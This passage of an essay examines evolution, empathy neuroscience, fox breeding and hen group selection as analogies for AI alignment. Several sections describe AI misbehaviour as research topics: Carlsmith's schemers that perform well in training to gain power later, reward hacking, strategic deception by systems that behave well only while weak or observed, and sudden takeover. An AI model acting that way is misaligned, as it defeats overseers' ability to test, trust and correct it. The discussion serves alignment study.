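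The human genome has reached the modern world almost unchanged, including its instructions for building a brain that finds sex rewarding. The same instructions that worked in the ancestral environment now produce different results. But the genome supplies rewards rather than finished behaviour, so the nearest equivalent in AI would be a team that kept an old scoring rule after the tasks had changed. Pope's objection doesn't rule out that kind of failure, but it removes much of the support for the idea that a finished system will suddenly change its behaviour after training.

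In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope also argues that evolution could not penalise our ancestors for wanting ice cream because they had none, whereas developers can expose a system to a temptation during training and penalise it for giving in. The same point applies to condoms. This is a real advantage, but it covers only the temptations that developers think of, and someone designing such tests for early humans would have had to think of condoms long before they existed.

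### Fitness as a measurement

Kaj Sotala objects to the first of the four claims, that natural selection favoured fitness. He argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* that selection only favours particular traits, and that fitness measures how strongly it favours them.

Peppered moths are his main example. Suppose soot has blackened the trees, so that birds easily find light moths, and a light moth leaves three surviving young on average while a dark one leaves four. If the young always match their parent's colour, a population that starts evenly split will be about 88 per cent dark after seven generations. Once the air clears, light moths gain the advantage and the population turns light again. A biologist can call both changes "selection for fitness", but nobody can predict from that phrase which colour will spread.

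According to Sotala, selection in humans favoured a mixture of wants, including sex, children, status and making things, and some way of weighing them against each other. People still have these wants. He doubts that our ancestors ever relied on the desire for sex alone to produce children, because hunter-gatherers could limit their families by killing or neglecting newborns, and a baby survived only if someone wanted to keep it. He also cites a 2022 survey in which 78 per cent of people had children or wanted them. On this view, a couple who stop at one child are weighing the same wants as their ancestors in different conditions, and an AI system trained to care about human values might go on caring about them just as reliably.

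One commenter on Sotala's post accepted its account of the biology but was not reassured about AI. The commenter argued that selecting for fitness always means selecting for whatever coincides with fitness at the time, and that developers who train for human values will likewise get whatever most simply matches those values on the training examples. Another commenter pointed out that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception because the mother has already gone through a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy, so cheap contraception changed a great deal.

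Sotala answers the first commenter well in one respect. Changes in the climate, predators and other members of the species alter which traits selection favours, whereas developers can hold their criterion fixed throughout training. A system trained that way should come closer to its target than a human does to fitness. But a fixed criterion won't help much if two goals lead to the same answer on every training example, because training will reward both equally however long it continues.

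### Eight billion people

Cannell accepts fitness as the standard and thinks humans have done very well by it. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* he counts copies of the genes that make a species what it is, and finds humans more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape. There are perhaps a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. He doesn't think it matters that many people have no children, since most individuals in many species fail to breed. He would count it as a real failure if a species became too intelligent to reproduce and died out.

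Humanity's survival is a poor guide to how likely intelligent species are to survive, because only a species that has survived can consider the question. Suppose that just one intelligent species in a hundred avoids dying out in the way Cannell describes. Its members would find themselves alive and conclude that evolution handles intelligence well, just as they would if 99 in a hundred survived. Cannell acknowledges this problem but replies that if such failures were common, we ought to find traces of them on Earth, such as the ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs. But if humans are the first species here to develop advanced technology, no earlier species had the chance to fail in this way, and the lack of ruins isn't evidence that such failures are rare.

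This bias explains why we find ourselves in a surviving species, but it doesn't fully explain why there are eight billion of us, since a species of a few million could also have this discussion. Our large population is therefore evidence for Cannell's view, but only weak evidence, because an observer picked at random is more likely to come from a populous species than a rare one.

TekhneMakre raises a different problem. Natural selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the species' numbers fall. Suppose that carriers of some gene leave 10 per cent more young than other members of their species, but that every member loses 0.2 per cent of its young for each percentage point of the population that carries the gene. The gene will spread until every member has it. The average animal then leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as many young as before,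 so selection has turned a steady population into one that shrinks by 12 per cent in each generation and may go extinct.

Cannell answers that populations burdened with such genes die out and others replace them, so selection between groups and species also counts. TekhneMakre thinks this accounts for only a tiny part of the selection that shaped humans. What counts as evolution's greatest success also depends on the measure used. In *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, tailcalled observes that a census of everything evolution has produced would arguably contain more bacteria and trees than people.

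They also disagree about the reason for the growth. TekhneMakre argues that people developed technology for their own purposes, and that the power it gave humanity increased the number of copies of human DNA only as a side effect. If so, the number may fall once people have enough power to do as they please. Cannell rejects forecasts as evidence, because predicting that humans will abandon fitness assumes what the pessimists are trying to prove. That rule seems fair, but it doesn't exclude the fall in births per woman since the 1960s, which has already happened.

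By the end of the debate, TekhneMakre has stopped calling humans misaligned with evolution, since evolution has no goals of its own. TekhneMakre instead offers the term "selection-misalignment" for cases in which a process selects strongly for one thing but produces an agent that pursues another.

Cannell's optimism also depends on there being many AI systems. A large population can serve a goal fairly well even if most of its members ignore it, because their errors partly cancel out, and he expects the same of a large population of AI systems. He agrees that the comparison with a whole species would no longer hold if the first very capable system were likely to take over the world suddenly. He compares that case to one medieval person seizing the world by magic, and puts the chance that the result would still be reasonably good for fitness at between 50 and 90 per cent. He considers this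 scenario dangerous but unlikely.

### Choosing sub-goals and instilling them

So far both sides have treated human motives as one thing that either serves fitness or doesn't. dynomight separates two parts of evolution's job, breaking fitness down into simpler sub-goals and getting people to pursue them. The sub-goals come from a 2010 list by the psychologist Douglas Kenrick and colleagues. For each one, dynomight guesses how strongly modern people pursue it compared with their ancestors, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (as strongly as ever).

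| Sub-goal | dynomight's guess |
|---|---|
| Immediate physical needs, such as food and warmth | 9.5 |
| Self-protection | 9 |
| Friends and family | 6 |
| Status and esteem | 10 |
| Finding a mate | 8 |
| Keeping a mate | 8 |
| Parenting | 7 |

The average is 8.2. Dynomight says the numbers are made up, but expects other people's guesses to lead to a similar conclusion. The average is also a poor measure of fitness, because someone who scored 0 on parenting and 10 on everything else would average 8.6 and probably leave no descendants.

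In judging evolution's success, dynomight counts only lasting sub-goals that clearly helped our ancestors to reproduce. Without that restriction, anything people like doing could be labelled a goal after the fact and counted as a success, even watching short videos on their phones. Natural selection never favoured these sub-goals for their own sake, so if people do pursue one strongly, that is some evidence that a process aimed directly at it would have done at least as well. Weak pursuit is harder to interpret, because the sub-goal may never have mattered much to reproduction.

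Evolution's success at instilling sub-goals and its errors in choosing them give opposite lessons for AI. People still care intensely about food, status and love in cities their ancestors could not have imagined, and learning where these desires came from hardly weakens them. A developer could conclude that training can instil a goal firmly enough to survive both a great change of surroundings and a full understanding of its origin. But the sub-goals do not include donating sperm, now the most effective way for a man to leave descendants, so a man could pursue all of them perfectly and still miss most of the fitness within reach. Instilling sub-goals more firmly also makes an error in choosing them harder to repair, because the person who holds them is less likely to correct it.

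It is unclear whether evolution's list of goals was wrong or whether evolution failed to instil the goals strongly enough. As dynomight notes, one can treat sperm donation as a curiosity and say that births are falling because people don't care enough about parenting. Parenting is on the list, so that would be a failure to instil it. If the list was wrong, AI developers should look for goals that will still be right when a system has more options. If the list was right but poorly instilled, they need stronger or better-directed training.

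People also accept substitutes for some sub-goals more readily than for others. A reader of dynomight's post remarked that most people would happily eat a sweet with no calories, yet would be horrified by a pill that gave them the joys of parenthood without a child. People go through difficult fertility treatment and adopt at great expense. Selection seems to have made parents care about the child as well as the feeling, and an AI developer would want to know how.

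### Selection over more generations

Reliable contraception has existed for only a few generations, which is almost no time for natural selection. If people differ in how much they want children, and pass some of that difference on to their children, those who want more will make up a growing share of the population. Twin and genetic studies have found that genes account for a modest part of the variation in family size. Jason Collins and Lionel Page (2019), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*, added this kind of inheritance to a population forecast. In their forecast, fertility in countries with low birth rates tended to rise again, because children from large families formed a larger share of each generation and partly took after their parents.

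How fast this happens depends on how many of those children take after their parents. Suppose 95 per cent of women have 1.5 children on average and the other 5 per cent belong to families that have three. The table shows average births per woman for the whole population if different shares of the daughters of large families go on to have large families themselves. The results are the same whether they do so because of genes or upbringing.

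| Daughters who keep to large families | Births per woman now | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.58 | 2.44 | 2.97 |
| Three in four | 1.58 | 1.84 | 2.15 |
| Half | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 |

If all the daughters follow their mothers, the population is growing again within about four generations, or a little over a century, but if half of them do not, it never recovers. Readers of Cannell's post argued over this point. One expected groups with high fertility, such as the Amish, to eventually make up most of the world's population. Another replied that such groups differ from their neighbours mainly in culture, which outside influence keeps eroding. The French birth rate is some evidence for the second view, since it began to fall around 1800, about eight generations ago, and is below 2.1 today.

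Even if fertility recovered, we would still want to know what people had come to value. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) is useful here because it sorts AI systems that do well in training by their reasons for doing well. Some aim for the reward itself, and others aim for something different that training happens to reward. A third group, which Carlsmith calls schemers, do well only as a way to gain power later.

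Three couples in the year 2400 might all understand natural selection and have eight children each, for different reasons. The first wants to leave as many copies of its genes as possible. The second adores babies. The third belongs to a movement that needs members because it hopes to govern the country in a century. Natural selection favours all three equally because they have the same number of children, whatever their reasons. If offered a treatment that replaces a child's DNA, the first couple would refuse, the second would accept, and the third would do whatever helped the movement. The third might also lose interest in large families once the movement had won.

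Carlsmith worries about the scheming motive because so many goals can produce it. Wanting fitness for its own sake is one particular goal, but a movement with almost any long-term aim has a reason to raise more members. He estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that, if developers used the ordinary training methods of 2023, a capable, goal-directed AI system that understood its own training would be doing well in it partly to gain power. There are also reasons to expect less scheming. Schemers have to do extra planning, which may make them perform worse, whereas a couple who simply love babies can have children without thinking about the next century. Training can also change a schemer's goals while it waits, much as children may leave the movement their parents had them for.

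Further selection would therefore probably raise birth rates without making people want fitness. Similarly, a developer who trains an AI system for longer on the same score may see the score keep rising without knowing why.

### What the case supports

If evolution is treated as a training run and each person as a trained system, contraception is an example of what Soares fears. Strong selection on one criterion produced minds that understand the criterion but have no desire to pursue it. This refutes the view that a system will adopt its training goal once it can understand it. But a single case gives little idea of how often to expect this failure in AI systems, particularly since nothing like modern contraception existed during the evolutionary "training".

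If evolution is compared to the developers, the fault lies in the brain's rewards, which stopped matching fitness when people's options changed. Natural selection needs many generations to revise those rewards, but developers can revise theirs between training runs if they notice the fault. This version of the analogy supports Pope's view that people simply learned from what they were given, but it also supports dynomight's warning that a firmly learned sub-goal can be the wrong one.

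*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. A breeder who wanted large families would have noticed the first condoms and bred only from couples who refused to use them. That would raise the birth rate much faster than nature does, but it would favour both the couple who adore babies and the couple with the political movement until the breeder found a way to tell them apart.

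## Care for children and concern for others

Evolution seems to have done better at shaping how parents treat the children they have. Most parents feed, protect and comfort them for years at great personal sacrifice, and many people also help strangers who can never repay them. According to *Neurobiology and the Development of Human Morality* (Narvaez, 2014), Darwin thought the two were connected and proposed that the moral sense first arose from the parental and social instincts of mammals.

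Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, and Segerie, a researcher at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, argue that evolution gave human brains a primitive sense of ethics and empathy. They think its partial success suggests that developers can do at least as well with artificial systems. But they don't think empathy was enough, because human intelligence has also led to wars, genocides and weapons of mass destruction. Societies have added five more layers of protection.

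| Layer | In people | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Inborn empathy and dislike of harming others | Designs that favour empathy (an open problem) |
| Parents and role models | Example, reward and punishment | Training on human examples and feedback |
| Constitutional | A few principles, such as the Ten Commandments | A short written set of principles |
| Legal | Detailed laws | Detailed rules, looked up as the task requires |
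| Social | People watch one another and expect honesty and reasons | AI systems that monitor each other, with people monitoring them, and tools for checking their reasoning |
| Enforcement | Police, prisons and armies | Containment and shutdown switches |

Baldi and Segerie admit that all six layers together have not made people entirely safe. They suggest that the problem may be too hard to solve completely, or that people ought to keep some ability to fight. It therefore matters how much of people's good behaviour comes from the genetic layer. Developers who matched evolution's success at that layer and did nothing else would have AI systems that still needed laws and police.

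### Why selection favours helping

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours a gene that makes its carrier help a relative at its own expense. The gene spreads if

rB > C

Here B is the number of extra young the recipient raises, C is the number the helper gives up, and r is how closely the two are related. The value of r is 1/2 for full siblings and for a parent and child, 1/4 for half-siblings, and 1/8 for first cousins.

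Suppose a young jay puts off nesting for a year to bring food to another nest. She gives up one chick, and the other nest raises three more than it would have. If the nest belongs to her full sister, rB is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one chick she gives up, so selection favours helping. For a half-sister rB is 0.75, and for a cousin 0.375, so selection works against helping.

Parental care is the most familiar case of helping relatives, but selection doesn't favour caring for every child equally. A mother is equally related to each of her young, so she leaves more descendants if she gives food to whichever will gain most from it. Selection has favoured burying beetle mothers that raise their larvae on the carcass of a mouse or small bird, and eat some of the larvae if there are too many for the carcass.

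Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that helping an unrelated animal can also benefit the helper if the recipient returns the favour. The helper gains on average if wb > c, where c is what it loses by helping, b is the value of a returned favour and w is the chance of getting one. A vampire bat that has fed well loses little by giving some blood to a starving neighbour, and may need the same help next week. If the bat loses 1 unit by giving and would gain 4 from a returned gift, it benefits on average whenever the chance of return is above one in four. Decety (2021) writes that sharing feelings also helps members of a group to coordinate, defend themselves against predators and bond with one another.

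These conditions don't specify what the helper wants. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, Batson (2009) argues that sympathy and compassion can make another person's welfare an ultimate goal, rather than a means to feeling better oneself. In a 1981 experiment, he and his colleagues had 44 students watch a woman who seemed to be receiving electric shocks, then offered them the chance to take her place. Of those who declined, some could leave after two rounds, while others would have to watch all ten. Students who only wanted to stop feeling upset would be expected to leave if they could do so after two rounds.

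Students who believed that the woman was unlike them behaved that way, with only 2 of 11 taking her place when they could leave, compared with 7 of 11 when they couldn't. Among students who believed that she shared their values and interests, 10 of 11 took her place even when they could leave. This supports Batson's view that concern for others can be real. But it is a little alarming that the researchers could switch that concern on or off with a few answers on a questionnaire, especially since an AI system might have little reason to see people as similar to itself.

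### How genes can aim care at a child

A woman's idea of her child is a pattern of connections that her brain forms as she gets to know the child. Her genome predates this pattern and doesn't specify where in the brain it will be. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner compares this limit to a problem that developers face. They may want an AI system to value trees, and the system may well learn what trees are, but they can't write a program before training that will find the idea of a tree among the system's weights.

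Turner concludes that genes can't directly build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death, family or cheating on a partner. They can build one that responds to simple sensory patterns, because the nerve cells from the eye arrive at a predictable place. A crude detector for cute faces, for example, could trigger a reward. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* points out that people have about 25,000 genes and roughly 100 trillion connections between brain cells, or four billion connections per gene. Genes can therefore set the rules by which the connections change, but can't specify what each one should come to mean.

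If the idea of a person formed in the same spot in everyone's brain, evolution might still have found it. Turner doubts that it does, because people blind from birth use parts of their brains quite differently yet still care about other people. He put the chance that genes can detect several interesting kinds of thought at about 3 per cent, which seems too low. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009) scanned the brains of people blind from birth as they listened to stories about what other people believed, and the active regions were much the same as in sighted people. A region contains millions of cells, so a shared region isn't precise enough for genes to locate a particular idea, but the finding does weaken the argument from blindness.

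Some of Turner's readers thought evolution had found a way around the problem. One pointed out that animals had working systems for hunger, danger and mating long before they had complex brains, so genes could connect new ideas to these old bodily signals. Another suggested that a simple inborn detector picks out roughly the right thing at the right moment in development, and a learned detector then takes over.

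Sheep seem to work much as the second reader suggested. Giving birth releases the hormone oxytocin in a ewe's brain, and for an hour or two she will accept almost any newborn lamb she smells. She learns its scent and afterwards drives other lambs away. Shepherds can get a ewe whose lamb has died to feed an orphan by dressing it in the dead lamb's skin. The ewe's genes supply a hormone and a short period of learning, which usually lead her to care for her own lamb because it is the one newborn beside her.

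In a similar case, goslings learn to follow whatever suitable object they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. The object is nearly always their mother, but it can be a boot or a box. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes suggests that a crude inborn detector selects what a learning circuit memorises, and that the circuit then stops learning for good.

Rats can be flexible about which other rats they help. In a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues, which Byrnes cites in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, rats freed trapped strangers of a breed they had lived with. Rats raised from birth among another breed freed strangers of that breed but not of their own. Their genes evidently made them ready to help other rats without determining which ones.

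### Byrnes's account of sympathy

Byrnes places the brain's learning system mainly in the cortex and striatum. The inborn system that issues rewards, which he calls the steering system, is mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering system can't understand a sentence such as "Anna has lost her job", but Byrnes proposes a way the news could still hurt her friend Tom.

Tom's steering system has crude detectors for human faces, voices and movements. When one fires, it switches on a signal that roughly means "thinking of a person". Other circuits learn which of Tom's thoughts tend to come with that signal, so in time just thinking of Anna can switch it on. The signal briefly turns his attention away from his own bodily feelings, so any idea of a feeling still active at that moment probably concerns Anna. Circuits that learned to recognise Tom's own distress then respond to hers.

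The steering system then turns her distress into a punishment for Tom, because an inborn setting has come to mark her as a friend. If it marked her as an enemy, her distress would be a reward. The effect is stronger when the encounter feels important to him. Byrnes thinks this circuit also explains much of the desire to be liked, since people often notice someone's feelings while that person is looking at them.

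Byrnes is very confident about the two systems and the crude detectors, fairly confident about the shift of attention, and much less sure of the particular circuit for compassion and spite. An essay in the magazine Asterisk reviews the evidence and reaches a similar judgement. In mice, a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types are in the regions that Byrnes assigns to the steering system, as one would expect if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there. Researchers have also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and company attractive. But the essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

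The evidence for inborn control of parental care is more direct. Virgin male mice usually attack pups. When Wu and colleagues (2014) switched on a small group of cells in the hypothalamus of such males, the males groomed the pups instead. Destroying the same cells made mothers and fathers neglect their young. In 1972 Joseph Terkel and Jay Rosenblatt exchanged blood between virgin rats and rats that had just given birth. The virgins began to care for pups within about a day, though they normally need several days with pups before they do so. In humans, Gettler and colleagues (2011) followed 624 men in the Philippines and found that testosterone fell sharply in those who became fathers and was lowest in fathers who spent the most time on childcare.

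These experiments show that evolution built care into the steering system of rodents, and probably of people, but they don't show how a person comes to pity a stranger. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that empathy needs no special mechanism. A brain that learns to predict its own rewards, he says, will apply the same predictions to other people, because seeing someone else hurt resembles being hurt. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, just as someone can like feta and dislike tofu. Children soon learn that they feel no pain when another child stubs a toe. If Millidge is right, AI systems may develop some empathy without developers designing it in. Byrnes's view implies that developers would have to build in a reward for it, and nobody yet knows exactly what that reward should be.

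### People as evidence about how values form

Turner and Pope think AI researchers have paid too little attention to how people come to care about things. Most people care about particular things outside their own heads, such as their friends and their dogs, so some process in the brain must produce these values. Researchers who wonder how an AI system could come to care about something can therefore start by studying how people do.

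They compare AI training to learning within a lifetime. They accept that evolution failed to make people want fitness, but think this matters little, because every child soon forms an idea of other people, whereas our ancestors never had an idea of fitness. Turner is also careful not to argue that AI systems will turn out fairly well because people do. He wants to understand how people's values form well enough to change the process and get a different value.

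One clue Turner offers is that blind people, who presumably miss many of the sights that trigger inborn rewards, are no less likely to care about others, as far as he can tell. If so, caring doesn't depend on getting every reward signal exactly right, which would be good news for AI developers because they will certainly get some wrong.

Research supports part of this. The brain scans described above suggest that people blind from birth think about other minds in much the usual way, although blind children tend to pass tests of understanding other people's beliefs later than sighted children. But these studies measured only how people understand others, not whether they care about them. Blind children also hear voices and feel touch from their first day, so they lack only one of several sets of cues.

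Sonuga-Barke and colleagues (2017) followed children whom British families had adopted from Romanian orphanages, where they had received very little individual care. Those who had spent more than six months there had much higher rates of lasting social difficulties as young adults, including excessive friendliness with strangers. Human social development can apparently cope with blindness, but not always with the lack of a responsive caregiver. For AI training, this suggests that a few missing signals may do little harm if others carry the same information, but that a good reward system can't make up for seriously inadequate experience.

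### How often care fails

Parental care fails often enough to measure. Stoltenborgh and colleagues (2015) combined surveys from around the world and found that about 23 per cent of people reported physical abuse in childhood, 18 per cent emotional neglect and 16 per cent physical neglect. Official figures are much lower because they include only cases that authorities confirm. In 2022, American agencies identified about 559,000 child victims, or 7.7 per thousand children, and an estimated 1,990 children died from abuse or neglect. Parents were responsible in most cases.

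Some of the pattern fits Hamilton's rule. Martin Daly and Margo Wilson compared fathers and stepfathers in Canada between 1974 and 1990. Each year, genetic fathers beat to death about 2.6 per million of their children under five, and stepfathers about 320 per million of their stepchildren that age. A Swedish study found no such gap, though Daly and Wilson disputed its analysis. Even in the Canadian data, more than 99.9 per cent of stepfathers did not kill a young stepchild this way in a given year, so whatever protects young children extends well beyond relatives.

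The United Nations counted about 458,000 homicides in 2021, or 5.8 per 100,000 people. At that rate, a person who lives for 70 years has about one chance in 250 of dying this way. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated that medieval England had more than 20 homicides per 100,000 people a year, compared with about one in the twentieth century. English genes can hardly have changed enough in 700 years to explain this drop. Most of it must have come from the later layers in Baldi and Segerie's table, along with better medicine, which saves people who would once have died of their wounds. Today's low rates therefore make evolution's own contribution look better than it was.

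Some people seem to develop hardly any empathy. Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by a lasting lack of empathy and remorse. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined studies of the general adult population and estimated its prevalence at 1.2 per cent by the strictest standard test, or 4.5 per cent across all the tests in use.

Ordinary people can also ignore the suffering of those who have no power over them. Slave traders put about 12.5 million Africans on ships to the Americas, and many who profited were presumably affectionate parents. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 50 million people were in forced labour or forced marriage in 2021. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, many of them after a life in close confinement.

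In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes explains how a brain with working sympathy can allow this. The circuit may not respond if someone isn't thinking about the victim, doesn't really see the victim as a person, regards the victim as an enemy or as unimportant, or believes the victim is fine. Sympathy can even motivate these mistakes, because another person's suffering is unpleasant and looking away is often an easier way to end the unpleasantness than helping. Looking away resembles reward hacking, because it removes the punishment without removing the suffering. A developer who punished an AI system for noticing human distress might similarly teach it to stop noticing. Byrnes thinks people look away less than they might partly because they enjoy imagining that others would admire their compassion, which they can do even when nobody is watching.

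### Love judged by fitness

Parental love looks like a success partly because humans are the judges. Burying beetle mothers eat some of their larvae, and if beetles had moral opinions, they might admire mothers who ate the number that was best for their fitness. Suppose an illness leaves a two-year-old girl unable to have children. Selection would favour parents who then gave more to her brothers and sisters, but most parents would love her as before, and their neighbours would be appalled if they didn't. Measured by fitness, this love is a mistake, though probably a rare one in the past, when parents could seldom have known that a child was infertile.

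This is a good reply to anyone who cites love as evidence that evolution succeeded by its own standard, but it is a weaker objection to Baldi and Segerie's hope. Developers want an AI system to have a lasting concern for someone else's welfare, and a loving mother has that concern whether or not it helps spread her genes. Her concern also carries over well to things her ancestors never encountered, such as schools and vaccines.

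But nobody chose the child as the object of a mother's concern. Selection favours spite as readily as kindness when spite helps an animal's genes spread, and Byrnes's circuit produces both. An AI developer has to choose what a system will care about and then produce that result, which is harder than producing a system that cares about something unspecified. Turner replies that what people come to care about is at least predictable. Parents don't worry that their baby will grow up to love objects such as door hinges instead of people. If researchers understood how the brain achieves this, they might be able to direct the same process at something else. Animal breeders have already had some success in selecting for friendliness without understanding the brain.

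### Kindness without equals

Human kindness developed among people of roughly equal strength. Even the strongest man in a band of hunter-gatherers had to sleep, and a few others could kill him if he became a tyrant. He also gained from helping others, in the sense of wb > c, because they could help him later. An AI system far more capable than people might not need their help or have any reason to fear them. The social, legal and enforcement layers would weaken too, because police can only control people who can't overpower them.

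People can be kind to those with far less power, and parents are the obvious example. Most mothers treat their babies well, even though a baby can't return a favour or take revenge and its mother could do almost anything to it when nobody is watching. But a baby shares half its mother's genes and will grow up, so parents who adopt an unrelated child are better evidence, as are people who give up meat for the sake of animals. Such people don't calculate whether kindness will benefit them. Rough equality may have been necessary for selection to spread kindness, but people can now be motivated by it even where that equality is missing.

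Pope and others who share his view add that developers needn't recreate the conditions in which kindness evolved, just as the principles that keep a bird in the air also work for a cargo plane carrying loads no bird could lift. Developers need to make one system kind to weaker beings, rather than a whole civilisation, so it may be enough to learn how the exceptions, people who already care about weaker beings, came to do so.

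The comparison with flight is encouraging but incomplete. Engineers could measure lift on a small wing and calculate it for a larger one, but nobody has a similar formula for kindness. A child also learns kindness among playmates who hit back, and might learn something else if they could always win by force. Hereditary monarchs are the closest thing to an experiment on this, and their behaviour is not reassuring.

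A human population can also tolerate some failures that a population of AI systems could not. If 1.2 per cent of people are psychopaths, a town of 1,000 has about 12 of them and 988 others to restrain them. Suppose that training an AI system had the same 1.2 per cent chance of going equally wrong, and that its developers ran 1,000 copies of the result. There would be a 98.8 per cent chance that no copy had the fault and a 1.2 per cent chance that they all did, with no sound copies to restrain them. Copying also helps developers, because what they learn by testing and inspecting one copy applies to the rest. Baldi and Segerie expect artificial networks to be easier to inspect than brains, because researchers can run far more controlled experiments on them. But they also warn that AI systems are capable of strategic deception, and a system that behaved well only while it was weak or under observation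 could pass many of the tests.

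## Breeding tame foxes and peaceful hens

Unlike natural selection, breeders have an aim, so we can ask whether they got what they wanted, as we would with AI developers.

### The farm foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness at an institute in Novosibirsk, Siberia. He suspected that the floppy ears, patchy coats and curled tails of many domestic animals were side effects of selection for docile behaviour. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the method, which Trut's group kept using after Belyaev died in 1985.

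Experimenters tested each pup every month from the age of one month until it was six or seven months old. An experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke and hold it. When the foxes reached sexual maturity, the staff sorted them into three classes. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle class put up with handling, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined at people. In the sixth generation the staff had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do.

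The group selected foxes for breeding by tameness alone. By the 1990s it was typically letting no more than 4 or 5 per cent of males and about 20 per cent of females breed. The staff didn't train the foxes, and limited their contact with people so that any change in behaviour would come from the genes. Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* gives the elite share for the sixth generation, and Trut gives the later figures.

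| Generation | Share of foxes rated elite |
|---|---|
| 6th | 2% |
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
| 30th to 35th | 70–80% |

A standard formula helps explain why the foxes changed so quickly. Breeders estimate the gain in one generation as R = h²S, where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average and h² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit. Trut's group estimated that genes accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people. If a breeder keeps the tamest 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females, the parents exceed the average by about 1.7 standard deviations, so their pups should exceed it by about 0.35 × 1.7 = 0.6 standard deviations. After five generations, the average fox would be as tame as the tamest one in 700 of the original stock. The formula becomes less reliable over longer periods because selection reduces the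 inherited variation.

From around 1970 the institute also bred a line for aggression, choosing the foxes that reacted most fiercely to people. Both lines came from farm foxes and lived in similar cages, but the tame foxes seek out human company, while the aggressive ones attack a hand near the cage. Selective breeding works as well for producing aggressive foxes as for producing friendly ones.

The foxes' friendliness also stayed close to what the test measured. When Trut's group put several tame pups in an enclosure together, the pups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's attention. The staff had selected for friendliness towards people and never scored how foxes treated other foxes.

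### Founders that were already tame

Belyaev began with farmed foxes, though popular accounts often say he turned wild foxes into pets in ten generations. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced his foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred them in captivity since the late nineteenth century. In 1928 Leo Frank, a fur-trade promoter, supplied 65 pairs from Prince Edward Island to start a Russian industry. A 1922 photograph shows him holding one of his foxes in his arms. Mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to young, pointed to Canadian ancestry in all 24 foxes tested from the experiment.

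Lord and colleagues also found that several of the physical changes, such as white patches on the coat, had appeared on the Canadian farms long before Belyaev's experiment. This weakens his theory that selection for tameness produced them. It weakens the finding about behaviour much less, since Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes differ from unselected ones in inherited ways. Trut herself had written that the founders were tamer than wild foxes and that Belyaev had skipped the first stage of domestication.

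The criticism does change what we can learn about AI from the experiment. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, a genetic study of the tame and aggressive lines, likewise attributes the rapid early change to variation the founders already carried. Belyaev mostly made an existing trait more common and more pronounced. He tried the same with wild river otters but gave up because few bred in captivity.

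A pretrained language model resembles the farm foxes more than the otters. It can already write like a patient teacher or a swindler, so further training may only need to favour the teacher. This is encouraging for virtues that people have often described in writing, but less so for those with few written examples, such as staying honest with supervisors who are far less capable than the model.

### Why the best layers made bad neighbours

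Breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs can reduce the number of eggs a farmer collects. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, which applies lessons from farming to the evaluation of scientists, the most productive hens in a coop are also the most aggressive, and they peck and cannibalise the others.

Suppose nine hens share a cage, and each lays 200 eggs a year if all nine are peaceful. A hen that pecks lays 10 more eggs a year but makes each of her eight cage-mates lay 3 fewer.

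| Pecking hens in the cage | Eggs from each pecking hen | Eggs from each peaceful hen | Eggs from the cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 200 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 210 | 197 | 1,786 |
| 5 | 198 | 185 | 1,730 |
| 9 | 186 | – | 1,674 |

A pecking hen always lays 13 more eggs than a peaceful hen in the same cage, so a farmer who compares individual records will keep choosing peckers. Each pecker lowers the cage's total by 14 eggs. Once every hen is a pecker, they all lay fewer eggs than the peaceful hens the farmer started with.

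William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, tried selecting whole cages instead. He housed the daughters of each cockerel together and kept or rejected each family as a group. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that yearly mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, about the same as for unselected hens that lived alone. Muir's 1996 paper reports that the yearly number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 over the experiment. Most of this gain came from hens living longer. Average survival over the year rose from 169 days to 348, while the laying rate of living hens rose by about a third.

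Housing families together made it easier to find the peaceful hens. Sisters often share a tendency to peck, so hens in a family of peckers harm each other and their cage produces a poor total. In mixed cages, peckers benefit by harming peaceful birds, and the totals differ less between cages.

Muir compared his hens with an unselected line, so his results don't show what would have happened if he had chosen the best individuals. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes a later experiment with Japanese quail that made that comparison. The researchers restricted the birds' access to food and bred two lines for higher weight. In the first line they considered only a bird's genetic effect on its own weight, and in the second they also counted its effect on the birds around it. After six generations, the first line was no heavier and more of its birds were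 dying, while the second had gained weight.

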